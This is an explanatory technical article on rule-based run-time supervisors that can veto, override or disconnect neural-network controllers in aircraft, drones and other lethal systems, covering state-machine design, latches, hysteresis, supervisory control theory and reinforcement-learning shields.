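# Rule-based supervisors that can shut down an AI component in lethal systems

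## What a rule-based supervisor is and why learned components are given one

A rule-based supervisor is a small, fixed program or circuit that monitors a machine and can overrule or disconnect the part that learned its behaviour from data. Engineers use them in aircraft, trains and weapons, where an error can kill and nobody can fully verify the learned part. The supervisor only has to detect a short list of dangerous conditions and hand control to something simpler when one occurs, so it doesn't need to be good at flying, driving or aiming.

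The US Air Force flew an example on 25 July 2023. A neural network controlled an XQ-58A Valkyrie, an uncrewed jet, during a three-hour sortie at the Eglin range in Florida, according to the Air Force Research Laboratory's *AFRL AI agents successfully pilot XQ-58A Valkyrie uncrewed jet aircraft*. The network had been trained by deep reinforcement learning (trial and error in simulation, with rewards for good results). In flight it received the aircraft's state, its safety limits and data on nearby objects, and commanded a roll rate, a throttle setting and a normal acceleration (how hard to pull up or push down, in g).

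The network's commands passed through software on the aircraft's own flight computer before reaching the control surfaces, as *STPA Applied to a Neural Network-Controlled Aircraft* (Bowers and Thomas, 2024) describes. The software clipped every command to a minimum and a maximum, and it disabled the network if the aircraft exceeded fixed speed or altitude limits. An automatic manoeuvre then brought roll and pitch to zero and steadied the aircraft at its current speed before a remote pilot took control. The pilot could also disable the network by hand at any time. The test team's hazard analysis assumed the network was a black box that "could do anything at any time".

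In this aircraft, the network is the learned component and the checking software is the supervisor. A trip occurs when the supervisor takes authority away from the learned component. The trip condition is the measurable test that triggers this, here a speed or altitude beyond its limit. The fallback controller is the simple, verified controller that takes over after a trip, and here it levels the aircraft. The safe state is a condition of the whole machine in which the hazard is acceptably low, here steady level flight under a human pilot.

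Engineers usually write the supervisor as a finite state machine, a program that is always in exactly one of a fixed list of states and changes state only by listed rules. A simplified version for the Valkyrie would need three states: remote pilot flying, network flying, and levelling off. Each change of state has a guard, a condition that must be true before the change can happen. Many supervisors also have a latch, a rule that keeps them in the tripped state until a deliberate reset, even if the cause has gone. A supervisor can fail by tripping when there was no danger, called a nuisance trip, or by not tripping when there was, called a missed trip.

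Bowers and Thomas judged this small design "effective but imperfect". The remote pilot's "autonomy mode" indication did not always mean that the network was in control, so the pilot could be mistaken about the aircraft's state. The team also could not easily change the speed and altitude limits, so they could test the trip only by flying the aircraft into its real limits.

### Machines that kill by failing and machines built to kill

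The term "lethal system" covers both vehicles such as aircraft and trains, which can kill people when they fail, and weapons, which are designed to kill but can fail by killing the wrong people or firing at the wrong moment. These systems differ in what a shutdown can achieve. A train is usually safe once it has braked to a stop, as is a weapon that stays unarmed. An aircraft in the air has no equivalent safe state, so something must keep flying it after the AI component is shut down.

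Combat aircraft belong to both groups, and tests so far have kept the two dangers separate. AFMC, the Air Force's materiel command, reported that the networks fought simulated opponents with simulated weapons in a follow-up Valkyrie flight. In July 2026, an AI agent flew a modified F-16 from the operational fleet. Smith (2026) reports in *AI Agent Flies Modified F-16 in DARPA, Air Force VENOM Test* that a test pilot stayed in the cockpit and could use a switch to transfer control between human and AI.

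A human with a switch can supervise an AI component, but may be too slow to check each command. The neural network in MonoRace, a Delft University of Technology racing drone described in Live Science's *World's fastest AI-powered racing drone outflies the best human pilots*, sends motor commands 500 times a second. No person can vet commands at that rate, which is one reason to use a program instead.

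### What a clean test record proves

The obvious way to gain confidence in a learned component is to run it for a long time and count the failures. A clean record proves less than one might expect. Suppose that failures arrive independently at a constant rate of λ per hour. The chance of seeing none in n hours is then e^(−λn). The 95% upper bound on the rate is the value of λ at which a clean record would have had only a 5% chance of occurring:

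e^(−λn) = 0.05, so λ = −ln(0.05)/n ≈ 3/n.

In commercial aviation, the most serious failures must be "extremely improbable", which *Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems* (Hobbs, Mote and colleagues, 2022) gives as a probability of 10^-9, or one in a billion, per flight hour. After n hours without a failure, the 95% upper bound on the failure rate is about 3/n, so demonstrating 10^-9 through testing would take 3 billion failure-free hours. That is about 340,000 years for one aircraft flying day and night, or 340 years for a fleet of a thousand. A single failure would raise the requirement to about 4.7 billion hours. Retraining the network produces a new component, so strictly speaking the count starts again from zero.

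By the same formula, a faultless three-hour sortie shows only that the failure rate is probably below one per hour. The Air Force Research Laboratory also reports that its algorithms matured over millions of simulated hours, but a network that learns by trial and error makes errors during much of that time. Even if a million of those hours counted as a failure-free test of the finished network in a perfect simulator, they would show only that the rate is probably below 3 in a million per hour, which is 3,000 times the airliner's figure. A test drone over a military range does not have to meet that figure, and testing can support more modest targets. For example, 3,000 failure-free hours support a rate of one in a thousand per hour.

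The bound also holds only for conditions like those of the test. Bolck, Vollenweider and colleagues (2026) report in *LINA's testing infrastructure enables AI to take-off in unmanned aerial vehicles (UAVs)* that the European Union Aviation Safety Agency, in a 2025 proposal on AI, asks for evidence from representative operating conditions and does not regard verification at design time as sufficient. That requirement seems right, but no practical amount of such evidence can establish a bound near 10^-9.

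### Why DO-178C fits learned components badly

Aviation has always required more than flight hours to clear its software. Under DO-178C, the main standard for airborne software, developers write requirements, derive test cases from them, run the tests and measure structural coverage, meaning which parts of the code the tests exercised. Code that these tests don't reach points to a missing requirement or a function that nobody asked for. *Run-Time Assurance Architecture for Learning-Enabled Systems* (Cofer, 2020) summarises the aim as showing that the software does what its requirements state and nothing else.

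This method can check little in a neural network. The source code is mostly a short routine that multiplies and adds. The network's behaviour depends on a large set of trained numbers that no engineer wrote, and nobody can trace any one of them to a requirement. Almost any single input runs through most of the routine, so coverage is easy to achieve and shows very little. Cofer, who works at the avionics maker Collins Aerospace, concluded that engineers could not yet rely on coverage or on formal methods (mathematical proofs about a program) to rule out unintended behaviour in such a component.

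### The bargain

Run-time assurance is the aviation term for using a verified monitor, switch and fallback to limit what an unverified function can do in operation. Engineers verify the small supervisor thoroughly instead of trying to verify the large learned component to the full standard. They design the connections so that the learned component can affect the machine only when the supervisor allows it.

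According to Hobbs and colleagues, the supervisor is generally simpler to verify than the learned component because it has no performance goals to meet. The verification work does not grow with the learned component, and engineers do not have to repeat it after retraining. The fallback can also be crude. *Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models* (2026) bases the approach on the principle that the safe controller need not match the learned one in function, as long as it is simple, verified and able to maintain or recover safety.

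In exchange, the supervisor has to meet the safety requirements that the learned component cannot. *ASTM F3269*, a paper by Nagarajan, Kannan and colleagues on the aviation standard for run-time assurance, gives the strict form of this rule, which is that if the learned function would have needed the highest design assurance level, every part that bounds it needs that level.

Cofer raises the harder question of whether engineers can define monitors and fallbacks that are easier to verify than the network. They can for an altitude limit, which takes one measurement and one comparison to check, but checking perception is more complicated. Cofer's team worked on an aircraft that steered along runways and taxiways using a network that estimated the centreline's position from camera images. To detect errors in the network's estimate, the supervisor needed another estimate to compare it with. The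 team built three, from GPS, conventional computer vision and inertial sensors, and added a monitor that checked whether the network's input resembled its training data. Further logic chose the most trustworthy estimate and commanded the aircraft to continue at normal speed, slow down or halt.

The engineers then trained a network only on morning images and ran it at four in the afternoon. The monitors intervened to keep the aircraft safe. The result is encouraging, though the team had chosen the fault it tested. This supervisor was no longer very small, but it was still built from traditional algorithms that engineers know how to verify, which is probably more important than its size.

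Hobbs and colleagues caution that although run-time assurance is meant to increase confidence in safety, engineers still need some confidence in the primary controller.

### Vetoing a command, taking control, stopping the machine

"Shutting down the AI" can mean three quite different things.

The mildest action a supervisor can take is to veto a single command. *An LLM-Agnostic, MAVLink-Based Drone Command and Control Interface* reports a simple case, in which a language model commanded a small drone inside a cage.

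In that 2026 paper, the language model sent the airborne drone a target 30 m outside its permitted area. The server that relayed the model's commands rejected only that one, and the drone held its position and later landed normally. The model remained in its role throughout the flight.

A supervisor can also alter a command instead of vetoing it. The Valkyrie's limiters did this crudely. Bowers and Thomas found that clipping each command separately does not stop unsafe combinations, and that limiters with no memory of past commands do not stop a growing oscillation. *Safety Guardrails in the Sky* (2026) describes a more refined version on an F-16, which changes an unsafe input as little as possible to respect limits on g, altitude and position. The flight tests supervised a human pilot, so they support the mechanism but do not show how well it would work with a learned controller.

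The supervisor can go further and take over control by disconnecting the learned component and letting the fallback controller run the machine, as happens on the Valkyrie when its supervisor trips.

The most drastic intervention is to stop the whole machine. Nagarajan and colleagues describe a German Aerospace Center study of low-altitude cargo drones in which leaving the permitted area triggers flight termination, to keep the drone from flying over people. Losing the drone is acceptable because nobody is on board, but doing the same to a passenger aircraft would itself cause an accident.

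### From governors to ASTM F3269

The idea is much older than software. James Watt's centrifugal governor of 1788 closed a steam engine's throttle as the engine sped up, regardless of what the engine was driving. An interlock makes an action physically or logically impossible until stated conditions hold. Hobbs and colleagues give the example of a lift, which cannot move with its doors open or open its doors while moving.

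The software version dates from 1998, when Seto, Krogh, Sha and Chutinan published the Simplex architecture, the form of run-time assurance that switches fully from an unverified controller to a verified one. Their paper was about upgrading control software safely while the system runs, and the architecture was applied to learned components later. In 2001 Sha described the principle as "using simplicity to control complexity". According to Nagarajan and colleagues, researchers at the Air Force Research Laboratory applied the name run-time assurance to the concept in 2013.

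Later work relaxed the original design. Phan, Grosu and colleagues (2019) note in *Neural Simplex Architecture* that the fallback in traditional Simplex keeps control permanently after a switch. Their version can return control to the network and retrain it after it causes a switch. Mehmood, Sheikhi and colleagues (2021), in *The Black-Box Simplex Architecture for Runtime Assurance of Autonomous CPS*, no longer required a fallback verified in advance and used run-time checks instead.

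Kucinski (2018), in *Air Force tests fully autonomous UAS control system*, describes an "autonomy watchdog" from Johns Hopkins University that sat between an AI computer and the autopilot of a hand-launched drone. Three days of flight tests showed that the watchdog could redirect the drone to a safety area when the drone approached a virtual border.

ASTM International, a standards body, turned the concept into an aviation standard, F3269, in 2017 and revised it in 2021. ASTM's *Standard Practice for Methods to Safely Bound Flight Behavior* (2021), a marked-up comparison of the editions, shows the change in reasoning. The 2017 text called verification of complex functions "too challenging" for conventional methods such as DO-178C. The 2021 text defines a complex function more broadly, as anything that has not gone through accepted design assurance, which includes both neural networks and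 ordinary car parts without aviation paperwork.

The current edition, ASTM's *Standard Practice for Methods to Safely Bound Behavior of Aircraft Systems* (2021), grew out of work on uncrewed aircraft but may also apply to crewed aircraft and ground systems. It allows a human to serve as the complex function or the fallback. It does not cover the integration of hardware and software. It lets a safety assessment set the assurance level of the supervisor's parts, which is looser than the rule Nagarajan and colleagues drew from the draft. Its appendices work through examples, including Auto GCAS, a system that pulls fighter jets away from the ground.

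Around the complex function the 2021 edition places four parts, all of them "assured", meaning that sufficient evidence exists of acceptable rigour:

- The input manager takes in trusted and untrusted data, checks them for consistency and passes on only data that the other parts may rely on.
- The safety monitor continuously evaluates the complex function, the larger machine or both, and selects which source should be in control.
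- The switch carries out that selection and passes exactly one output to the machine.
- The recovery function, ASTM's name for the fallback controller, generates outputs intended to keep the machine in a safe state. There may be several.

ASTM counts an operating condition as covered only if a monitor can detect the misbehaviour and a recovery function can deal with it. Nagarajan and colleagues write that if either the monitor or the recovery function is missing, the designer must build it or forbid the aircraft to operate in that condition.

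## The state machine and its states, transitions, latches and resets

Engineers choose a finite state machine for a supervisor mainly because they can write it down completely. Alshiekh, Bloem and colleagues (2017), in *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding*, define such a machine by six parts, (Q, q₀, Σ_I, Σ_O, δ, λ):

- Q is the finite set of states.
- q₀ is the initial state.
- Σ_I is the set of possible inputs.
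- Σ_O is the set of possible outputs.
- δ is the transition function, which gives the next state for each pair of current state and input.
- λ is the output function, which gives the output for each such pair.

Both functions have to be complete, meaning that they define a result for every combination of state and input. Because every case has an entry, engineers can list the cases, debate them in a review and have a computer check them one by one. This is harder in an ordinary program, where a case the programmer never considered leaves no visible gap in the code. Train protection systems are based on the same kind of table, with more states.

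### A drone inside a fence

Suppose that a neural network flies a small drone inside a geofence, a boundary set by coordinates. The design below is an illustration with round numbers. The supervisor runs on its own processor. Every 50 ms it reads its inputs, looks up the next state and sets a switch that determines which controller commands the motors. It has five states:

- Self-test: the supervisor checks its sensors, memory and switch. The fallback controller has the motors, and on the ground it keeps them still.
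- Standby: the operator flies the drone through a conventional autopilot.
- Learned control: the network flies the drone.
- Fallback: the fallback controller moves the drone away from the fence and hovers.
- Locked out: the fallback controller lands the drone, and the network cannot regain control.

The network's computer sends a short message, called a heartbeat, every 50 ms to show that it is still running. A cycle counts as clean if every reading is valid, the supervisor predicts no breach of the fence, and fewer than three consecutive heartbeats are missing. A separate calculation makes the prediction and sends the state machine only a yes or a no. The margin is a second line, 20 m inside the fence.

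In each state the supervisor takes the first row whose condition holds:

| Current state | Condition | Next state |
|---|---|---|
| Self-test | Drone airborne, or a lock-out stored in permanent memory | Locked out |
| Self-test | Drone on the ground and every check passes | Standby |
| Self-test | Anything else | Self-test |
| Standby | Clean cycle, drone inside the margin, operator presses consent | Learned control |
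| Standby | Anything else | Standby |
| Learned control | Clean cycle, no stop command | Learned control |
| Learned control | Clean cycle, operator presses stop | Standby |
| Learned control | Anything else, first trip of the flight | Fallback |
| Learned control | Anything else, second trip of the flight | Locked out |
| Fallback | Operator presses stop | Locked out |
| Fallback | Clean and inside the margin for the past 5 s, operator presses consent | Learned control |
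| Fallback | Anything else | Fallback |
| Locked out | Drone on the ground, technician turns a key | Self-test |
| Locked out | Anything else | Locked out |

Strictly speaking, this machine has more than five states, because it also stores the number of missed heartbeats (0 to 3), the time spent inside the margin (0 to 100 cycles) and whether the flight has already had a trip. That makes at most 5 × 4 × 101 × 2 = 4,040 states. The table uses ten yes-or-no inputs, which allow 1,024 combinations per cycle, so the transition function has about 4.1 million entries, all of which a laptop can check in seconds.

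One flight might go as follows:

| Time (s) | Event | State afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| 0.00 | Operator switches the drone on | Self-test |
| 8.00 | All checks pass | Standby |
| 60.00 | Operator, hovering inside the margin, presses consent | Learned control |
| 95.00 | Supervisor predicts a breach (first trip) | Fallback |
| 97.50 | Drone is back inside the margin and the timer starts | Fallback |
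| 99.00 | A gust pushes the drone out and the timer returns to zero | Fallback |
| 99.60 | Drone is inside again and the timer restarts | Fallback |
| 101.00 | Operator presses consent too early | Fallback |
| 104.60 | Timer reaches 5 s | Fallback |
| 106.20 | Operator presses consent again | Learned control |
| 130.00 | Last heartbeat arrives before the network's computer crashes | Learned control |
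| 130.15 | Third heartbeat in a row is missing (second trip) | Locked out |
| 152.00 | Drone lands | Locked out |

Between 130.00 s and 130.15 s the motors follow a stale command, and at 10 m/s the drone covers 1.5 m in that time. Tripping on the first missed heartbeat would cut this to 0.5 m but would cause many nuisance trips. If the link loses one message in a thousand at random, a single loss occurs about every 50 seconds, while three in a row occur about once in 1.6 years of continuous flight.

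### Defaults, priorities and watchdogs

In every state, the "anything else" row leads to a state in which the network has no control. The network keeps control only while the supervisor can confirm that everything is normal, so an invalid input causes a trip. For the same reason, the network has no control at power-up, when the supervisor has not yet confirmed anything.

A state that restricts the network does not always restrict the machine. A supervisor that cut the motors at power-up would be safe on the ground, but it would crash the drone if a brief loss of power restarted it in flight. The fallback controller therefore controls the motors during self-test, so the drone lands if the supervisor restarts in flight.

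Two conditions can hold in the same cycle, as when the operator presses stop just as the supervisor predicts a breach. If the stop command took priority, the operator would receive a drone already heading for the fence, and the trip count would stay at zero. The table avoids this by accepting the stop command only in a clean cycle, so the trip takes priority. In the fallback state, stop takes priority over consent, because an operator who sends both has probably made a mistake and landing is the safer response.

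Heartbeats show when the network's computer has crashed, but the supervisor can crash too. A frozen program cannot report its own failure, so engineers add a watchdog timer, a separate hardware counter that the supervisor must reset in every cycle. If the counter reaches its limit, say 100 ms, the circuit moves the switch to the fallback controller and restarts the supervisor. The restarted supervisor detects that the drone is airborne and locks the network out. This works only if the switch defaults to the fallback position when it receives no signal, and if the fallback controller doesn't depend on the supervisor's processor.

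### Latches and who may release them

Not every supervisor has a latch. *Comparing Run Time Assurance Approaches for Safe Spacecraft Docking* (2021) gives a rule for one without. At each step the supervisor predicts the state one step ahead under the primary controller's command u_des, and chooses the command it will actually send:

u_act = u_des if the predicted state lies in the safe set, and u_act = u_b otherwise,

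where u_b is the backup controller's command. The choice starts afresh at every step, so the primary controller regains control as soon as its next command passes the test.

This would be a poor rule for the drone. Once the fallback controller has turned the drone away from the fence, the predicted breach disappears, often within a second, but the network that steered toward the fence has not changed. A latch keeps the network from regaining control until someone has had time to consider why it did so.

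An aircraft can have one supervisor that corrects an AI component's commands and another that disconnects it. In *Systems Theoretic Process Analysis of a Run Time Assured Neural Network Control* (2022), Hobbs, Heiner and colleagues analysed the hazards of a hypothetical flight test in which a neural network would fly a wingman into formation with a crewed lead aircraft. The inner supervisor has no latch. It alters the network's commands as little as it can to keep the wingman inside a geofence and clear of the lead. The outer supervisor, already part of the test aircraft, trips when quantities such as angle of attack, sideslip or speed cross set thresholds. A trip turns off both the network and the inner supervisor and hands the aircraft to a safety pilot. Hobbs and colleagues require the inner supervisor to work within the outer one's thresholds, so the outer one should normally disconnect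 the network only if the inner one's corrections fail.

The hand-back in that test is also deliberate. A test engineer on board switches the network on for each planned test point and off afterwards, and the safety pilot can take control at any time. The drone table similarly divides the authority to reset. After one trip, the operator can return control to the network, because they can see where the drone is and whether the area is clear. After two trips in one flight, a fault in the network or its computer is the more likely explanation. Nobody can diagnose such a fault from the ground during the flight, so only a technician with the flight log and a key can clear the lock-out.

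### How a missing row or an easy reset causes harm

Suppose a designer had instead written the learned control state to trip if the predicted distance to the fence falls below zero, and otherwise carry on. If the satellite receiver then fails and returns the special value "not a number", standard computer arithmetic evaluates the test "less than zero" as false. The supervisor detects no breach and leaves the network in control without a valid position. If the fault lasts eight seconds at 10 m/s, the drone can fly 80 m, past the fence and over people it was meant to protect. A reviewer who read each row would find nothing wrong with it, because the fault is a missing row for invalid readings. Under the table above, the first invalid reading causes a trip.

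If a reset is too easy, it can undo a successful trip. Suppose the operator's consent were enough to return the drone to learned control. The supervisor trips at 95.00 s, the alarm sounds, and the operator presses the reset button half a second later out of habit. The drone is still moving outwards and is now closer to the fence than when the supervisor tripped, so the network that caused the trip regains control with less room to recover. The supervisor may trip again at once, but by then the fallback controller could be unable to stop the drone in time.

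Resets can become too easy in less obvious ways:

- If the supervisor accepts a button that the operator holds down, a stuck or taped button makes every reset automatic. The supervisor should accept only a fresh press.
- If a lock-out lives in ordinary memory, switching the drone off and on clears it. The table therefore reads permanent memory during self-test.
- If a designer lets the operator move from fallback to standby, which seems a reasonable courtesy, the operator can press stop and then consent and skip the five-second wait. Each row looks sensible alone. A search through all sequences of states finds the shortcut immediately.

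Reconnecting a network in flight also weakens some safety arguments. *Towards Safe Reinforcement Learning with Reduced Conservativeness* (2026) describes a supervisor for drone flight control that approves an action by calculating which states it could lead to. One of its checks assumes that the current state is already safe. The paper's justification is that the supervisor runs from launch, so the drone never reaches an unsafe state. That justification does not apply when someone engages the supervisor mid-flight, so the transition from standby to learned control requires testing the drone's position and readings again.

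### Switching back and forth

A supervisor that trips correctly every time can still make the machine behave badly. *Runtime Safety Assurance Using Reinforcement Learning* (2020) uses a simple hand-written switch as the baseline for a simulated six-rotor drone. A recovery controller flies the drone when its distance to the geofence is δ or less, and the primary controller flies it otherwise. A larger δ makes the drone safer but leaves the primary controller less room to work.

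With a single threshold and no latch, control can switch back and forth when the drone is near the threshold. The recovery controller moves the drone a few centimetres inwards, the primary controller regains control and moves it back out, and the sequence repeats. With a 50 ms control cycle, the drone could change controllers 20 times a second. The motors receive a jerky mixture of two sets of commands, and the drone makes no progress. The proof that the recovery controller works may also not apply, since it usually assumes that the controller can finish its manoeuvre.

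The first fix is hysteresis, which means separating the trip threshold from the return threshold. In the drone example, a predicted breach of the fence causes the trip, but the drone may return to learned control only once it is at least 20 m inside the fence. The fallback controller therefore has to bring it that far in. *Onboard Safety Guarantees for Racing Drones* (2022) describes the problem for a drone with a human pilot. A backup controller that only stopped the drone at the boundary would leave the pilot stuck there with almost no authority, so the design also moves the drone a set distance inwards before stopping it.

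Time limits also help. *SWIFT-Nav* (Ji, Bamdad and Cruz, 2025) describes a drone controller with three modes (travel, learned control and landing) that combines hysteresis with two timing rules. A debounce counter delays a change of mode until the condition for changing has held for N consecutive steps, which filters out brief disturbances. A minimum dwell time of T seconds limits the drone to one change of mode every T seconds. The drone must also have a clear line of sight to its goal before it leaves learned control. Otherwise, it could leave that mode while still behind an obstacle and have to re-enter it immediately.

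Ji and colleagues tested the design only in simulation. Their learned mode takes over near obstacles, whereas the network in the fence example loses control near danger. A safety supervisor can therefore delay the return to network control for any length of time, but a dwell time or a long debounce on the trip itself would leave the network in control during an emergency. The 150 ms wait for missed heartbeats is such a debounce, so the designer has to leave enough room inside the fence to allow for it.

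### Proving that the switching ends

A dwell time limits how often a machine switches, but the machine could still switch forever and never finish its task. The drone avoids this with a crude rule that a second trip ends the network's flight, so the mission fails whenever two nuisance trips occur. *Reversible Simplex Supervision with Post-Action Debt Accounting for Goal-Reaching RL* (Heydari Shahna, Kim and Mattila, 2026) allows repeated returns and proves, under stated assumptions, that the switching must end.

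The supervisor gives every state of a robot a number V, which is zero at the goal and never negative. After each action by the learned component, the supervisor checks whether V has fallen by a required amount. If not, a recovery controller takes over. By then the robot has already carried out the rejected action, which may have raised V. Δ denotes the largest possible rise.

At the start of each recovery j, the supervisor records the value of V as B_j. The learned component may return only when V has fallen to B_j − δ or lower, where δ is a fixed amount larger than Δ. A minimum time must also have passed, and the robot must be in a region where the learned component is approved to act.

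After the return, every accepted action lowers V further. Only the action that causes the next trip can raise it, and by at most Δ. So

B_(j+1) ≤ B_j − δ + Δ.

V is therefore at least δ − Δ lower at the start of each recovery than at the start of the one before. Because V cannot fall below zero, the number of recoveries is at most 1 + V_max/(δ − Δ), rounded down, where V_max is the largest possible value of V. If V_max is 100, Δ is 2 and δ is 5, the robot can have at most 34 recoveries. The proof also shows that every stretch of learned control or recovery ends, so the robot reaches its goal in finite time.

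The proof assumes that the supervisor knows the robot's exact state at every sample, that the mathematical model covers everything the robot and its disturbances can do, and that the learned component does not change. Engineers must also do calculations in advance to establish the bound on the debt and show that the recovery controller works from every state in which it might take over. Some designs will fail these calculations, and the proof does not apply to them. Even when a design passes, the calculations cover the robot's state during learned control only at the sampling instants, not between them.

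The robot reached its goal in all 20 simulated runs with the repayment rule and in 18 of the same runs without it. In the other two, the supervisor stopped because it found no permitted way to continue. With the rule, returns to learned control fell from 796 to 320. However, the learned component and the recovery controller each reached the goal in all 20 runs on their own, so these simulations don't show that the task needed a supervisor. Heydari Shahna and colleagues also ran 24 trials on a 6,000 kg robot, where the supervisor triggered eight recoveries, all of which ended in a return to learned control. They state that the experiments do not verify the assumptions. The robot estimated its position from cameras, so at least the assumption of exact knowledge can hold only approximately in those trials.

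### Letting a computer derive the supervisor

A computer can also construct the supervisor, rather than only check a table that a person has written. In supervisory control theory, an engineer writes a model of the machine and a model of the requirements, and an algorithm builds the supervisor from them. *Model Properties for Efficient Synthesis of Nonblocking Modular Supervisors* (2020) traces the theory to papers by Ramadge and Wonham from 1987 and 1989.

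The theory describes the machine, which it calls the plant, by the events that can happen in it. The supervisor can disable controllable events, such as engaging the network. It cannot disable uncontrollable events, such as a gust or a failed sensor. A requirement is controllable if no uncontrollable event can push the plant outside it. In symbols, let L be the set of event sequences that the plant can produce, K the set of sequences that the requirement permits, including all their beginnings, and Σ_u the set of uncontrollable events. Then K is controllable if

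KΣ_u ∩ L ⊆ K.

A requirement is controllable only if it permits every uncontrollable event that can actually occur after a permitted sequence. *Supervisory Control for Behavior Composition* (2016) gives the example of a machine that may break. A requirement that the machine never breaks is not controllable, because no supervisor can prevent it from breaking.

When a requirement is not controllable, the algorithm looks for the largest part that is controllable. It deletes every state that violates the requirement, then every state from which an uncontrollable event leads to a deleted state. It also deletes states from which the plant can no longer complete its task, so that the result is nonblocking. It repeats these deletions until no more are needed, and the remaining states define the supervisor. According to *Compositional and Abstraction-Based Approach for Synthesis of Edit Functions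 for Opacity Enforcement* (2019), combining two controllable and nonblocking solutions gives another such solution. So if any solution exists, there is a single least restrictive supervisor.

Under the original theory, if the drone must never cross the fence, the network can never be allowed to fly it. While the network is flying, the uncontrollable event "breach predicted" can occur, followed by the uncontrollable event "drone crosses the fence". The algorithm therefore deletes the state after the crossing, then the state after the prediction, and then the learned-control state. The supervisor can then guarantee safety only by disabling the event "engage the network".

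A supervisor in the original supervisory control theory can only forbid events, while a trip makes something happen. *Supervisory Control Theory with Event Forcing* (Reniers and Cai, 2024) extends the theory so that the supervisor can force certain events, which then pre-empt uncontrollable ones. If the supervisor can force a trip after the prediction and before the crossing, the state after the prediction is safe to keep and the network may fly. The paper shows that a least restrictive supervisor still exists in this setting and gives an algorithm to compute it. Whether the trip comes before the crossing depends on the prediction being early enough, which the algorithm takes from the engineer's model.

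The supervisor may also be unable to observe every event. *Supervisory Control with Event Forcing Under Partial Observation* (2026) restates the classical result that a supervisor can then enforce a requirement exactly only if the requirement is both controllable and observable. A requirement is observable, roughly, if two histories that look the same to the supervisor never call for different decisions. This condition fails if the network freezes while another program on its computer keeps sending heartbeats, because the supervisor receives the same signals as it would from a healthy network. Changing the state machine cannot fix this. The engineer has to change the signal, for instance by having the network's own output generate the heartbeat.

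### Shields for reinforcement learning

A shield is a supervisor that an algorithm derives for a component trained by reinforcement learning. The engineer states the safety requirement in temporal logic, which adds operators such as "next", "until" and "always" to ordinary logic (*Verification-Guided Shielding for Deep Reinforcement Learning*, 2024). The engineer also supplies an abstraction, a coarse finite model of how the surroundings can respond to each action.

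Alshiekh and colleagues treat the problem as a game between the system and its environment. The environment can pick any response the abstraction allows. The system picks an action and loses if it ever enters an unsafe state. The algorithm finds the winning region, the set of states from which the system can stay safe whatever the environment does. The shield then permits an action only if it leads to a state in that region.

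One example is a 100-litre water tank. When the valve is open, 1 to 2 litres flow in per second, and 0 to 1 litre flows out per second whether the valve is open or closed. The tank must never overflow or run dry, and the valve must keep each setting for at least three seconds to limit wear. The algorithm produces a shield that refuses to open the valve above 93 litres, whereas a person might write a rule to close it at 99. Three seconds at 2 litres per second could add 6 litres, so opening at 93 leads to 99 at worst, while opening at 94 could fill the tank. Closing the valve could lower the level by up to 3 litres before it can reopen, so the shield keeps it open until the level reaches 4. The requirement takes four lines to write, and the game has 602 states.

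A shield can act before the learned component chooses, by giving it a list of safe actions, or afterward, by replacing an unsafe choice with a safe one. Replacement also works for a component that has finished training, but it requires the shield to stay in place after training because the component may never learn to avoid unsafe choices.

Alshiekh and colleagues prove that the shield enforces the requirement and blocks an action only when some environment consistent with the abstraction could otherwise cause a violation. Both proofs depend on the abstraction. In the game, the system wins if the environment breaks the abstraction, so the shield no longer has to enforce the requirement after that point. If a faulty pump delivers 3 litres per second and so breaks the abstraction, the tank can overflow without contradicting the proof.

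Requiring safety against every possible response can rule out most useful actions, so later shields often accept a small probability of failure. *Easy-to-Use Shielding for Reinforcement Learning* (2026) trained a simulated agent on a slippery grid with lava, using shields with risk thresholds of 0.01 and 0.001. The shielded agents learned well and had only a few violations, while an unshielded agent reached a reasonable score but kept slipping into the lava throughout training. A few violations are acceptable on a grid, but a lethal machine would need a far smaller threshold and strong enough evidence for the model's probabilities to support it, which again raises the problem of testing for rare failures.

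Speed is less of an obstacle. In *Shields to Guarantee Probabilistic Safety in MDPs* (2026), various shields tested on two drone models took 377 to 1,471 seconds to process a million actions, including simulation time. That is about 0.4 to 1.5 ms per action, well inside a 50 ms cycle, although a processor on a small drone would probably be slower.

### Hand-written rules against derived ones

In *A Safety-Critical Decision Making and Control Framework*, Aksjonov and Kyrki (2022) wrote emergency-braking rules by hand to supervise a neural network that turned a simulated car left across oncoming traffic. They chose rules for their transparency, but warn that universal hand-written rules are extremely complicated to design and prone to hidden errors. Their own rules cover one oncoming vehicle and one point where the two paths cross, which is a small part of what a driver meets at a junction.

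Rules that are correct on their own can also cause errors when combined. *Guarded Deep Learning using Scenario-Based Modeling* (Katz, 2020) defines an override rule as a triple ⟨P, Q, α⟩. If P holds for the network's inputs and Q holds for its outputs, the system takes action α regardless of what the network chose. Each rule is a small state machine that can block some of the network's outputs, and the system uses the highest-scoring output that remains.

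In Katz's example, a system has two inputs and two possible actions. One engineer adds a rule that the system must take action 2 whenever the first input is positive and larger than the second. Another engineer worries that the network might always choose action 2, and adds a rule that forbids it once it has been chosen three times in a row. If the inputs stay at 2 and 1 for long enough, the first rule blocks action 1 and the second blocks action 2, so the system has no action left. Katz's applications were job scheduling and network traffic, where a halt is a nuisance, but a drone that receives no command may fall.

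Katz recommends checking automatically for such deadlocks after adding each new rule, and using the failing sequence the check finds to repair the rules. Designers can also protect against deadlocks by keeping one action that no rule may block. In Katz's rule for a job scheduler, that action is "pass", which starts no job. On the drone, the equivalent is handing control to the fallback controller.

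A derived supervisor avoids deadlocks and missing cases by construction, provided that the model is right. But reviewers have to trust the model, the requirement and the program that derived the supervisor, because few people could usefully read through 602 states for a water tank, let alone the far larger number for an aircraft. An omission in the requirement is as dangerous as a missing row in a table, because the algorithm enforces the requirement exactly as written.

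It is probably best to write the modes by hand and derive the parts that need planning ahead. The drone's five states and 14 rows fit on a page, an operator can learn them, and a computer can check every entry. The distance from the fence at which the network must lose control should probably be derived. As with the water tank, the correct limit depends on what could happen over the next few seconds, and a person's first guess is likely to trigger the switch too late.

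## The trip condition and how it is calculated

The calculation behind the drone's "breach predicted" input has to flag a breach before the drone reaches the fence. No controller can stop a moving machine instantly, so if the supervisor acts only at the fence, the drone will cross it.

### Breaking no limit is not the same as being safe

Hobbs and colleagues distinguish two sets of states, where a state means everything that matters about the machine's motion, such as its position and speed. The constraint set contains every state in which the machine is within all its limits. The safe set contains every state from which the controller in charge, here the fallback controller, can keep the machine within those limits from then on. In their example, a car two feet from a wall and moving at 100 mph is in the constraint set because it has not hit the wall, but it is outside the safe set because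 it cannot stop in time.

For the car, the boundary of the safe set is easy to calculate. A car that brakes at b from speed v travels v²/(2b) before it stops, so it is safe only if its distance d from the wall satisfies

d ≥ v²/(2b), or equivalently v ≤ √(2bd).

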